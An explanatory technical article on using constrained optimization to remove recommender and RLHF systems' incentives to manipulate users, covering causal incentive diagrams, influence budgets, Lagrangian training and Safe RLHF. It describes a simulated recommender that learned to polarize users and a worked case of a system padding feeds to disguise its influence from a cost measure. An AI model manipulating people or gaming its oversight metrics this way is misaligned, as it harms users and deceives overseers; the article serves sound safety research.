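# Constrained optimization as a tool for ruling out manipulative incentives

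## Why maximizing reward can favor manipulation

Constrained optimization is the search for the best value of some quantity among only those choices that satisfy stated limits, such as the lightest bridge that can carry a given load. AI safety researchers have proposed using it for systems that learn from people's reactions, because such a system can sometimes score higher by changing people than by serving them. News feeds and video recommenders are rewarded for clicks and watch time, chatbots are rewarded for ratings, and all of them influence the people who produce those signals. Limits on the objective are an attempt to remove the incentive to change people for a higher reward.

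This worry applies only if preferences can be changed. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) collect evidence that they can. People come to value an option more after choosing it. They view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Feeds and other tools steer attention, and what people attend to plausibly affects what they come to want. Kanwal and Tran say that most alignment research still treats preferences as fixed targets to infer and satisfy.

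### A news recommender as a decision problem

A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of a system that acts step by step. It consists of the possible states of the world, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a numerical reward for each step. For a news recommender, the action is the choice of articles to show, the state includes the user, and the reward is commonly one point per click.

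A policy is the rule by which the system chooses an action in each situation. The return is the total reward over an episode, say one user's first month, and the horizon is the number of future steps whose reward counts when the system chooses an action. With horizon $H$, an optimal policy $\pi$ maximizes the expected return

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right],$$

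where $R$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and arriving in state $s_{t+1}$. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that search for such a policy by trial and error: the system acts, receives reward, and adjusts the policy so that actions with high returns become more likely.

In the formula, the user is another part of the world. A user's tastes change from one step to the next, and the articles affect how they change. A policy that exploits this counts as better if it yields a higher sum of rewards.

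In a hypothetical example, a recommender has one user for 10 days. Each day the user is either "varied", with many interests, or "narrow", wanting extreme political content. The user starts varied. The recommender can "serve" the user's current interests or "push" extreme content.

| User today | What the recommender shows | Clicks today | User tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| varied | serve | 5 | varied |
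| varied | push | 2 | narrow |
| narrow | extreme content | 9 | narrow |

No other content earns more than 9 clicks a day from a narrow user. A recommender that never pushes collects 5 clicks a day, or 50 over ten days. One that pushes on day 1 collects 2 clicks that day and 9 on each of the nine days after it, or 83 in all. Pushing loses 3 clicks on the first day and gains 4 on every later day, so delaying it lowers the total, to 79 for a push on day 2 and 75 for a push on day 3. Pushing is worse than never pushing only on day 10 (47 clicks against 50), when no days remain to make up the loss. The optimal policy is therefore to push on day 1. This can happen without any designer wanting it, and even though the reward contains no term for opinions.

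### Influence, side effects and manipulation

Influence is any difference a system makes to a person's beliefs, preferences or other mental states, relative to a stated baseline. The baseline is how the person's preferences would develop under a reference policy, such as inaction or random recommendations. Influence is very common and often welcome, as when a news service informs its readers.

A manipulative incentive exists when a system can raise its return by changing a person's beliefs or preferences. Influence that earns the system nothing is a side effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for telling the two apart. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended the payout, because he would have had no reason to light the fire if the payout had been certain anyway. The loss of the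 car was a side effect, because he would still have lit the fire if the car had been certain to burn anyway. The same test applies to the news example. If the user were going to turn narrow on day 2 whatever the recommender showed, serving on day 1 would earn 5 + 81 = 86, which beats the 83 from pushing. Pushing is therefore worthwhile only because it changes the user. "Intention" here refers to which outcomes make a policy worthwhile and doesn't require an inner life.

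Manipulation is a narrower and more disputed idea. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) find four elements in proposed definitions: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They use covertness to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, where the person knows about the influence and assents to it, and from coercion, where the person knows but does not assent. Harm is harder to define because doing so requires judging which changes in a person are bad.

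An incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system with too little data or weak training may not learn to exploit an incentive, and a language model can pick up manipulative phrasing by imitating novels and web pages, without being rewarded for it. Some products also need an incentive to change what people believe, such as software that orders math exercises so that students learn faster. Even so, Carroll and colleagues expect that a good share of the manipulative behavior that systems learn will come from training incentives, and designers can alter those incentives. The technical proposals therefore mostly target incentives and leave the definition of manipulation to others.

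### A graphical test for the incentive

One can find such incentives before training anything by drawing a causal influence diagram. This is a graph with three kinds of node: decisions, which the system makes; utilities, which it tries to maximize; and everything else that matters. Arrows show what affects what, and arrows into a decision show what the system can observe when it decides. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a content recommender as a running example. The decision is which posts to show, and the utility is clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which in turn affect the clicks, so the user's opinions after seeing the posts sit between the decision and the utility in the graph.

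Their central concept for present purposes is the instrumental control incentive. Roughly, it exists over a variable $X$ when an optimal policy's return depends on its action's effect on $X$, so that controlling $X$ is a means to reward. The formal condition is that, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ and some alternative decision $d$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathrm{pa}^D].$$

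Here $U$ is the return, $\mathrm{pa}^D$ is what the system observes when it decides, and $U_{X_d}$ is the return in a hypothetical world where the system acts as it does but $X$ takes the value it would have had under $d$. In the news example, the whole 10-day plan counts as one decision. The optimal plan shows extreme content every day and earns 83. If the posts stay the same but the user remains varied throughout, as under a plan of always serving, extreme content earns 2 clicks a day and the return is only 20. The incentive is present because the two returns differ.

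Because the condition uses an inequality sign, the concept covers more than manipulative incentives. It also includes an incentive to keep a person's tastes as they are. If users with narrow tastes clicked less than users with varied tastes, the optimal policy would leave users' tastes varied, and its return would still depend on its effect on those tastes. Ward and colleagues therefore describe the condition in terms of whether an optimal policy would benefit or suffer from control over the variable.

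Checking the inequality requires a full numerical model. The diagram alone is enough to settle a slightly weaker question, whether it admits an instrumental control incentive over $X$. Everitt and colleagues prove that it does if and only if a directed path runs from the action through $X$ to reward. The path is necessary because, without it, either the action cannot affect $X$ or $X$ cannot affect the return, and in both cases the two sides of the inequality are equal.

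To prove the "if" half, the supplement to *Agent Incentives* builds a model that has the incentive. The action is 0 or 1, every variable along the path copies the one before it, and everything else is set to 0. The only optimal action is 1, which gives a return of 1. If $X$ instead took the value it would have had under action 0, the return would drop to 0.

A diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one set of numbers compatible with the diagram produces it. A missing path therefore rules the incentive out, but the presence of a path shows only that it is possible. If narrow users clicked exactly as varied ones do, the news example would have the same diagram and no incentive. The path must also run all the way from the recommender's posts, through the thing being influenced, to its reward. A recommender could earn more reward if it could choose the opinions its users arrive with, but its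 posts cannot change those opinions, so the diagram admits no instrumental control incentive over them. It does admit one over the opinions users hold afterward, and one over the clicks themselves, which is the incentive the designers wanted.

In systems that learn from people's responses, the unwanted causal path from action to person to reward is hard to avoid. Ward, Everitt and colleagues explain why in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group. A person has to see an output before judging it, so the action affects the person. The person's judgment is the feedback, so the person affects the reward. This applies both to a "like" on a post and to a rater's score on a chatbot's answer.

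The method handles only one decision at a time, though that decision can be the choice of an entire policy for a Markov decision process. The arrows in the causal diagram must be correct, and such diagrams poorly represent causal relations that change over time. A path doesn't show how strong an incentive is, so a gain of 33 clicks and a gain of a thousandth of a click look the same. The analysis describes optimal policies, which training does not always produce.

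### A simulated recommender that learned to polarize

Experiments can partly settle whether training would find such a strategy. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in 2019 that it would, and his chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* repeats the claim that algorithms that pursue clicks over the long term will learn to make people more predictable in what they click. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) provided the first demonstration, in a simulation. Evans and Kasirzadeh use "user tampering" to mean a recommender's manipulation of users' opinions, preferences and beliefs as part of a policy to increase long-term engagement.

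Suppose two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she cares about politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The platform's records of the two are identical, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Any accurate diagram of the system therefore needs a node for preferences that the platform never observes. Recommendations affect these preferences, which in turn affect later clicks, so the diagram contains a path from recommendations to clicks through the user's preferences.

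In Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation, a recommender made 30 consecutive recommendations to one user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and received one point per click. Each user had a separate probability of clicking on posts from each source. The "strong left" user began at 0.4 for left-wing posts and 0.1 for each of the others. The other four users were a moderate left, a centrist, a moderate right and a strong right. Each post from the opposing side raised a partisan user's probability of clicking on posts from their own side, multiplying it by a factor between 1.01 and 1.10 (1.055 on average), up to a ceiling of 0.75. This effect is loosely based on field research in which exposure to opposing views often hardened people's own.

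The learner used Q-learning, a method that builds a table of estimated returns for each action in each state. Evans and Kasirzadeh chose it over the neural-network version that a real platform would need because the simple version provably converges toward the optimal policy. The learner could observe only how many posts from each source it had shown and how many of them the user had clicked, not the user's click probabilities.

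In 10,000 test episodes per user, the learned policy went through three phases with partisan users. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the episode testing reactions to centrist and left-wing posts. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, which the user rarely clicked. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the user now clicked more often. For right-wing users, the pattern was the same but with left and right reversed. For the centrist, whom the simulated dynamics could not polarize, the policy recommended posts in proportion to the user's initial tastes. The same phases appeared with four users not included in training.

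Tampering increased reward only slightly. For the strong-left user, seven or eight right-wing posts at the average factor raise the chance of a click on a left-wing post from 0.4 to about 0.6. By a rough calculation, this gains less than one click per episode over showing left-wing posts throughout. Evans and Kasirzadeh also found that a crude policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the episode and then stuck with the best-performing source, earned a return similar to the tampering policy's. Training still produced the tampering policy repeatedly, so even a small gain in reward can be enough to favor manipulation.

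The experiment could not establish that real users give a recommender the opportunity to increase its reward through manipulation, because its designers built that opportunity into the simulation. The 2021 version concluded that a media recommender built solely with reinforcement learning is "necessarily either unsafe, or almost certainly commercially unviable", but a simulation with five users is not enough evidence for that claim. A later revision ends with a call for caution and acknowledges that the environment was highly abstract.

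More recent evidence comes from a 2023 field experiment on the social network X, reported by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They randomly assigned active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised engagement and moved political opinion in a more conservative direction. According to Nature Asia, 4,965 users took part, and the effects persisted after people went back to a chronological feed. That persistence may help explain why earlier experiments on Meta's platforms, which switched the algorithm off, found little change in attitudes. The X experiment is good evidence of influence, but it doesn't establish whether the algorithm gained engagement because opinions moved, as a manipulative incentive would require.

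### Why a better reward is hard to write

Changing the reward to favor good effects on users and punish bad ones would require somebody to write down which preferences people should have. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls this an "unenviable task". It uses the term "delicate state" for a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. There may be no defensible ranking of political beliefs, and even if there is, it may be wrong to build one into a machine. Leaving beliefs out of the reward does not remove the incentive to manipulate them. A reward for clicks leaves them out, but still creates that incentive because beliefs affect clicks.

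Users' own judgments are an unreliable check on manipulation because they change as the users change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially rates that influence at −100, but once he is a conspiracy theorist, he rates each further instance of it at +100. If the system scores every step by Bob's preferences at that moment, the optimal policy over any horizon longer than two steps is to convert him and keep him converted. Click-based reinforcement learning works in roughly this way, since each click reflects the user's preferences at the time of the click.

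Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences avoids that result but can reward the system for keeping those preferences in place. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system first measures his preferences, the optimal policy will feed him conspiracy theories indefinitely and hinder him from changing his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives. Each either rewards some influence that looks undesirable or is so risk-averse that doing nothing is the only optimal behavior in many settings.

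We also can't use the mathematics to determine which version of Bob is right. If we replaced the conspiracy theories with a healthy habit that a person dislikes at first, the same numbers would describe influence that many people would welcome. Asking users directly doesn't give a neutral measure because, as Kanwal and Tran stress, the way one elicits a preference helps to form it. In the news example, a satisfaction survey on day 10 might well be positive.

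### Restricting the objective instead

The alternative is to keep the imperfect reward and restrict how the system may pursue it. In the news example, any such restriction has to make serving preferable to pushing, even though pushing would add 33 clicks. A designer can cap influence, so that the system maximizes clicks only among policies that stay within the cap, however many clicks other policies would add. A designer can instead subtract a penalty for influence from the reward, but a large enough gain still outweighs the penalty. A third approach ignores any reward that comes through the user's preferences, so the system gains nothing by changing them, although it may still change them as a side effect. Shortening the horizon removes later clicks from the calculation, so the system no longer has a reason to sacrifice clicks on day 1. Finally, a designer can require the policy to stay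 near a trusted one, which limits every kind of departure from it, including forms of manipulation nobody has thought to describe.

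## A budget on influence (constrained Markov decision processes)

A cap on influence has a standard mathematical form. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a Markov decision process that keeps a second running total next to the reward. Each step incurs a cost $C(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, and a policy is admissible only if its expected total cost stays within a budget $d$:

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

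Here $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return of the policy $\pi$, and $J_C(\pi)$ is its expected total cost over the episode. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget. Most uses of the framework don't involve persuasion. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) motivate the framework with a factory robot that must learn to assemble a product without hurting people working nearby.

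A budget requires the designer to define a measure of influence and set a limit on it, but not to decide how many clicks a change in a user's opinions is worth.

### The news recommender on a budget

In the news example, let the cost be 1 for each day a user spends narrow, and let the budget be $d = 3$. A push loses 3 clicks and each narrow day after it gains 4, so a push that leads to $n$ narrow days adds $4n - 3$ clicks to the 50 from never pushing. Pushing on day 1 leads to nine narrow days, which is over budget. Pushing on day 7 leads to three, so it is admissible and yields 59 clicks.

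But the budget applies to the expected cost, which gives the recommender a better option. It can push a random third of its users on day 1 and never push the rest. The average cost is then a third of 9, which is exactly 3, and the average return is (83 + 50 + 50)/3, or 61.

| Policy | Clicks per user | Narrow days per user | Users narrow on day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| never push | 50 | 0 | none |
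| push everyone on day 7 | 59 | 3 | all |
| push a random third on day 1 | 61 | 3 on average | a third |
| push everyone on day 1 | 83 | 9 | all |

No policy within the budget earns more than 61 clicks. Each push loses 3 clicks, so the recommender gains more per narrow day when it spreads that loss over more narrow days. A push on day 1 spreads it over nine and gains 33/9, or about 3.67, clicks per narrow day, while a push on day 7 gains 3. At the day 1 rate, three narrow days add 11 clicks.

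A budget in expectation can therefore concentrate the harm on a few people. Each user in the unlucky third is narrow for nine days, three times the budget, while the others are never narrow. The policy picks that third at random only because all users in the example are alike. If some users turned narrow more easily, the optimal policy would tend to select them.

We could instead require that no single user exceed three narrow days. That rules out the lottery and loses only 2 clicks per user, but it's not obviously better for users. All of them are narrow on day 10 under the individual limit, compared with a third under the lottery. The cost function doesn't count narrow days after the episode ends, so if narrow tastes last, the individual limit permanently changes three times as many people. Which policy is worse depends on whether the harm lies in the time a person spends narrow or in being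 changed at all, and the designer has to decide that when writing the cost function.

An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that involves no chance, but a CMDP may require a lottery, as Eitan Altman showed in the standard textbook on the subject in 1999. Csaba Szepesvári explains the reasoning in a blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). For limits on long-run average costs, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that an optimal policy never needs to randomize in more than $K$ states when there are $K$ constraints. *Constrained Markov decision processes for response-adaptive procedures in clinical trials* (2024) derives a similar bound for finite horizons from Altman's theorems. The news example is consistent with this, since it has one constraint and its optimal policy leaves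 one choice to chance, on day 1.

A designer might want to forbid lotteries anyway. As *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out, a company that rolls dice to decide what each customer sees will face questions about accountability. But forbidding lotteries can reduce the reward, in the worst case by the whole gap between the best and the worst policy. The best deterministic policy is also harder to find. Linear programming can find the best randomized policy efficiently, whereas finding the best deterministic one is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) gives an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal deterministic policy in reasonable time. It also handles limits that must hold in every episode, the kind that would protect each individual user.

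### Training with an adjustable price

A linear program needs a complete list of states and the probability of every transition. Nobody has these for a real audience, so practical methods turn the constraint into a price and let the training process adjust it. The derivation starts from the Lagrangian,

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda \left( J_C(\pi) - d \right), \qquad \lambda \ge 0,$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one unit of cost. Imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then picks $\lambda$ to make $L$ as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can push $L$ down without limit by raising the price. If the policy is within budget, the opponent can do no better than $\lambda = 0$, which leaves the plain return $J_R(\pi)$. A policy that maximizes $L$ against this opponent must therefore stay within budget and earn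 the highest return available there, which is the original problem:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\lambda \ge 0} L(\pi, \lambda).$$

Training alternates between the two players. With $\lambda$ fixed, the term $\lambda d$ is a constant, so improving the policy is ordinary reinforcement learning with the adjusted reward $R - \lambda C$. The training process then measures the cost of the new policy and changes the price:

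$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \alpha \left( J_C(\pi) - d \right)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

In the news example, we can't work out the right penalty once and keep it, because no fixed penalty singles out the lottery that pushes a third of people. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per narrow day, pushing on day 1 scores $83 - 9\lambda$ and never pushing scores 50. The best policy is therefore to push everyone if $\lambda$ is below 33/9 and no one if it is above. At exactly 33/9, the two policies tie at 50, and so does every lottery between them, including some that are far over budget.

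The same abrupt change in behavior occurs in practice as the penalty coefficient rises. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and incurred a cost for leaving a smaller safe area. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot incurred very high costs. With a coefficient of 5, it avoided the costs but never learned to earn any reward.

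An adjustable price creates a different problem, because the policy may never settle. Suppose the news recommender's price starts at 0, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and the policy becomes fully optimal for the current price in every round. The recommender pushes everyone for seven rounds while the price climbs by 0.6 a round to 4.2. It then pushes no one for two rounds, and the price falls to 3.6. One more round of pushing everyone takes the price back to 4.2, and the cycle repeats. The recommender pushes everyone in one round of every three, so its average policy over each cycle is exactly the optimal lottery. But no single round's policy resembles that lottery, and the policy the company deploys depends on when it stops training. Szepesvári shows the same oscillation in a smaller example. The policy there converges if it changes slowly compared with the multiplier, but *Constrained MDPs and the reward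 hypothesis* observes that nearly all published methods with two speeds change the multiplier more slowly than the policy.

If the system learns from live users, the early rounds of training, when the policy is over budget, affect real people. With an adjustable penalty, only the policy at convergence is sure to meet the constraint. Constrained Policy Optimization, proposed by Achiam and colleagues, aims to keep every intermediate policy near the budget. At each update, it considers only policies whose average KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another) from the current policy is at most some small $\kappa$. Among these, it picks the one with the highest predicted return whose predicted cost is within $d$.

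The predictions come from data that the current policy collected, and the new policy will visit somewhat different states, so they can be wrong. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how wrong:

$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later costs count for less. The quantity $\varepsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action and the old policy choose every action after it.

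This guarantee is weak when the future matters a lot. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, the possible overshoot is about $1{,}400\,\varepsilon$. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 makes the bound uninformative. The method did better in experiments than the bound guarantees. It held costs close to the limit in every simulated robot task, while the adjustable penalty often corrected too much or too little. One run with an adjustable penalty stayed roughly within its limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the cost spiked. Starting with a very high penalty prevented violations in the simplest tasks but substantially reduced the return. The spike is the more worrying result for influence, because a system could likewise discover an effective way to change people faster than the penalty can adjust.

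### Kanwal and Tran's limit on preference change

Kanwal and Tran write a budget for preferences themselves. Their system maximizes an estimate of a person's well-being, subject to several limits on how it may change that person. The one they call bounded influence compares the system's policy $\pi$ with a baseline policy $\pi_0$. If $\theta_t$ is the person's preference state at time $t$, the divergence at that time is

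$$\Delta(t) = \mathrm{dist}\left( \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t] \right),$$

and a policy is admissible only if

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \le B \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \text{ for all } t.$$

The first condition limits the cumulative divergence to a budget $B$, and the second caps each step. The distance can be Euclidean if preferences are a list of numbers, or a measure of difference between probability distributions if they are tendencies to choose one thing over another.

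Kanwal and Tran present the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits how far a person may be from the baseline at any moment. If political preferences are measured from −1 to +1, with a baseline of 0 and a cap of 0.2, the system may swing a person from −0.2 to +0.2 overnight but may not move the same person to 0.3, even over ten years. To limit speed, the formula would have to bound how much the gap changes from one step to the next. Under the cumulative budget, a permanent shift of 0.01 uses up 0.01 at every step, so over a long enough horizon it exhausts any budget, whereas a large shift that soon fades may stay within it.

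A more serious difficulty is that the formula averages the preference states before it measures the distance. Suppose every user would be at 0 under the baseline, and the system moves half of them to −0.8 and the other half to +0.8. The average is still 0, so the divergence is 0, and the system has polarized its whole audience without using any of its budget. Applying the constraint to one person at a time doesn't help if the policy can push that person either way with equal probability. Representing preferences as probabilities doesn't help either, because a mixture of people certain to vote left and people certain to vote right has the same average as a crowd of undecided voters. Something similar happened in Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulation, where the recommender hardened left-wing users in one direction and right-wing users in the other, and most of those shifts would cancel in the average.

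The obvious fix is to measure how far each person's preferences end up from where they would have been under the baseline, and then average those distances. Opposite shifts then add up. But nobody can observe the same person under both systems. Kanwal and Tran's formula has the advantage that a platform can estimate its two averages with a randomized experiment that gives some users $\pi$ and others $\pi_0$. A compromise is to compare the full distribution of preferences in the two groups. This detects polarization, but it misses a system that makes some left-wing users right-wing and an equal number of right-wing users left-wing.

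The cap also does little about concentration. In the news example, if a varied user scores 0 and a narrow user scores 1, with constant serving as the baseline, the divergence on any day is the share of users who are narrow, and the cumulative divergence is the average number of narrow days per user. With $B = 3$ and $\delta_{\max} = 1/3$, the cap permits the lottery, which puts all the harm on a third of the users by making them narrow on each of nine days. It forbids pushing everyone on day 7, which spreads the harm evenly, because the divergence jumps to 1.

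Kanwal and Tran leave open how to represent preferences, which distance to use, how large $B$ and $\delta_{\max}$ should be, and which baseline to choose. Penalties on preference shift also require choosing a baseline. They note that a baseline of no intervention works for limiting manipulation, but not when a person's existing course already involves addiction or discrimination. The system would also have to infer the unobserved preferences from behavior and language. The divergence is a distance between averages, so it can't be added up state by state, and the linear program for ordinary CMDPs doesn't apply as it stands. Kanwal and Tran offer no training algorithm and ran no experiments.

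### Budgets on harm scores, length and driving errors

The closest experimental evidence comes from language models trained with budgets on quantities other than influence. The best-known method is Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. It extends reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model learns to write responses that score well with a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people prefer. In Safe RLHF, people judge which of two responses is more helpful and, separately, which is more harmful. Researchers train a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmfulness judgments. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) describes, training then uses an adjustable multiplier to maximize the expected reward while keeping the expected cost below a threshold. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement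 Learning* (2026) still uses this objective as the standard constrained form of RLHF.

The harm budget seems to reduce helpfulness little, if at all. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) compares training on the reward alone with Safe RLHF and with its own method, which infers the constraint from preference data. Lower costs mean less harm.

| Training method | Mean reward | Mean cost | Judged less harmful than the starting model |
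|---|---|---|---|
| reward only | 2.78 | −0.57 | 60.7% |
| Safe RLHF | 4.05 | −2.97 | 76.5% |
| inferred constraint | 4.22 | −3.03 | 82.1% |

A constraint cannot raise the highest achievable reward, so the reward-only run presumably stopped well short of the maximum. The last column shows that training on reward alone already made the model less harmful, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* attributes to a positive correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness in language. The news example is the opposite, because the extra clicks come from the narrow days. When manipulation increases reward, a budget on it will probably reduce reward more than these results suggest.

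Because the harm budget applies to an average, very safe responses can offset unsafe ones, much as the users left alone in the news lottery offset those it pushed. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its experiments, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe near the end of Safe RLHF training. Its alternative method sets every negative cost to zero, so safe responses can't offset unsafe ones. With this method, only a few responses per batch remained unsafe.

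Later work has moved further from constraining only the average cost. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) keeps an expected-cost budget but describes it as a relaxation of a limit on the costs of individual outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains against a pessimistic version of the budget, then separately tests whether the finished model meets the actual budget. It reports that this method produces safe models with high probability, based on experiments with three language models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The test guards against an unlucky sample of responses, but it relies on the cost model's scores, so it would not reveal an error in the cost model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, RAD, which constrains the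 whole distribution of costs.

Harm scores are estimates, so it is hard to tell whether a model has kept to its budget. Length is easier to check because one can count tokens, the word fragments that language models write. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained two small reasoning models to solve math problems while keeping the average number of tokens within a limit. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) trained a vision-language model to plan a car's path, with limits on how often the car could collide, leave the drivable area or drive in the wrong direction. Both papers used an adjustable multiplier.

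| Quantity on test problems | Before | Limit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, DeepScaleR-1.5B (Liu and colleagues) | 5,176 | at most 2,000 | 2,462 |
| Average tokens, DeepSeek-1.5B (Liu and colleagues) | 9,940 | at most 1,500 | 2,914 |
| Scenes with no at-fault collision (Girgis and colleagues) | 95.3% | at least 99% | 95.7% |
| Scenes within the drivable area (Girgis and colleagues) | 78.9% | at least 99% | 92.8% |
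| Scenes in the correct direction (Girgis and colleagues) | 97.8% | at least 99% | 98.9% |

The loss in performance was modest. The math models' accuracy fell by 0.78 and 2.08 percentage points, and the driving model's score for progress along the route fell from 0.836 to 0.796. Its overall driving score rose from 0.651 to 0.774 because that score heavily penalizes violations. But the models missed every limit in the table on the test, one by nearly a factor of two.

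The math models had kept close to their budgets during training. The test problems were different, and the models could write up to 32,000 tokens on each, against 4,000 in training. The first model averaged 3,976 tokens on problems from AIME, a hard competition, and 1,556 on an easier set. Liu and colleagues chose an average budget so that hard problems could use more tokens. That is sensible for length, but it means a policy can be on budget for one mix of problems and over it for another. The driving model did worse still on a second set of scenes, which were synthetic and unlike its training data. Its three rates there were 85.3%, 83.0% and 89.7%.

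Girgis and colleagues also found that a multiplier can lose its influence on the policy. Their training method, GRPO, samples several outputs for the same input and scores each relative to the others, dividing by how much the scores vary. If the reward and costs are added before dividing, as is usual, a term that varies a lot gains influence and one that varies little loses it, whatever the multipliers are. In one driving run, the limit on leaving the drivable area had nearly all the weight, and the model still missed it by a wide margin. Standardizing each term separately before adding them raised compliance from 88.7% to 92.8%. Adding the terms first would be a particular concern for a rare harm, since its cost hardly varies from one output to the next.

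*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) constrains the model's internal activations instead of using a training budget. The method uses examples labeled safe or unsafe to find a region of activations that corresponds to safe text. Whenever the activations for the next token fall outside this region, the method moves them back in before the model continues. On Llama2-7B, this cut the average success rate of nine attack methods from 12.92% to 0.26%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam, changed by 0.1 percentage points. The protection was weaker on Qwen2-1.5B, where attacks still succeeded 11.81% of the time, down from 27.57%. Ministral-8B wrote incoherent text under many of the attacks, a problem that MMLU did not detect. Because this kind of limit applies to each token, safe passages can't offset unsafe ones, but someone has to label the examples.

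### When the cost is manipulation

Manipulation is much harder to score than token use, which can be counted, or apparent harm, which people can judge by reading a response. It depends on what the person would otherwise have come to believe, which a transcript doesn't show. It is also often covert, so a rater who reads one conversation may see nothing wrong with any sentence in it. The same article can inform one reader and be one of many steps in radicalizing another, and the effect may appear only weeks later. A cost model trained on raters' comparisons would therefore learn to detect only the manipulation that raters can recognize.

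Some design choices that work for limiting length would also be perverse for limiting manipulation. Liu and colleagues cap their multiplier so that a correct answer that exceeds the length budget always scores higher than a wrong answer within it. If the budget limited manipulation instead, the same kind of cap would ensure that succeeding through manipulation always scores higher than failing honestly.

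Even with a perfect measure, a budget leaves the incentive in place. In the news example, the constrained optimum still pushes users because narrow users click more. If the posts stayed the same but nobody turned narrow, the lottery's return would fall from 61 to 40, so the instrumental control incentive survives. Each extra unit of budget adds 3.67 clicks, so an optimal policy uses all of it. Trained policies can do the same. In a grid-world test, Girgis and colleagues allowed an agent to step on lava or run low on battery in 1% of cases, and the rates of both rose toward the limit as the multipliers adjusted. They describe this as the policy using "its available cost budget". This behavior is right if the budget represents an acceptable amount of harm, but poor if the designer hoped the system would stay well below it.

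A budget also creates an incentive to distort the measurement. Suppose the news company counts a day as narrow if nearly all of a user's clicks go to political content. The recommender can pad a narrow user's feed with recipes and celebrity news, which lowers that user's clicks from 9 to 8 but makes the day count as varied. It can then push everyone on day 1 and pad six of the nine narrow days, which earns 77 clicks instead of 61. The measured cost is 3, exactly on budget, but the true cost is 9.

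The multiplier measures the strength of this incentive. At the constrained optimum, each narrow day carries a penalty equivalent to about 3.67 clicks, so the recommender gains from any disguise that loses fewer clicks than that per day. Tightening the budget strengthens the incentive. With $d = 3$, the disguise is worth 16 clicks per user. With $d = 0$, an honest recommender would never push and would earn 50 clicks, while one that pads all nine narrow days would earn 74, so the disguise is worth 24. Replacing the click statistics with a survey by an outside firm would make this particular trick harder, but the recommender has already influenced the people who answer the survey.

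## Penalties for shifting preferences in recommender systems

Instead of capping the system's influence on users' preferences, a penalty lowers the system's objective at a fixed rate as that influence grows. The designer no longer has to set a limit but still has to decide what to penalize. The main method for deciding this comes from research on agents that damage their surroundings while pursuing a goal.

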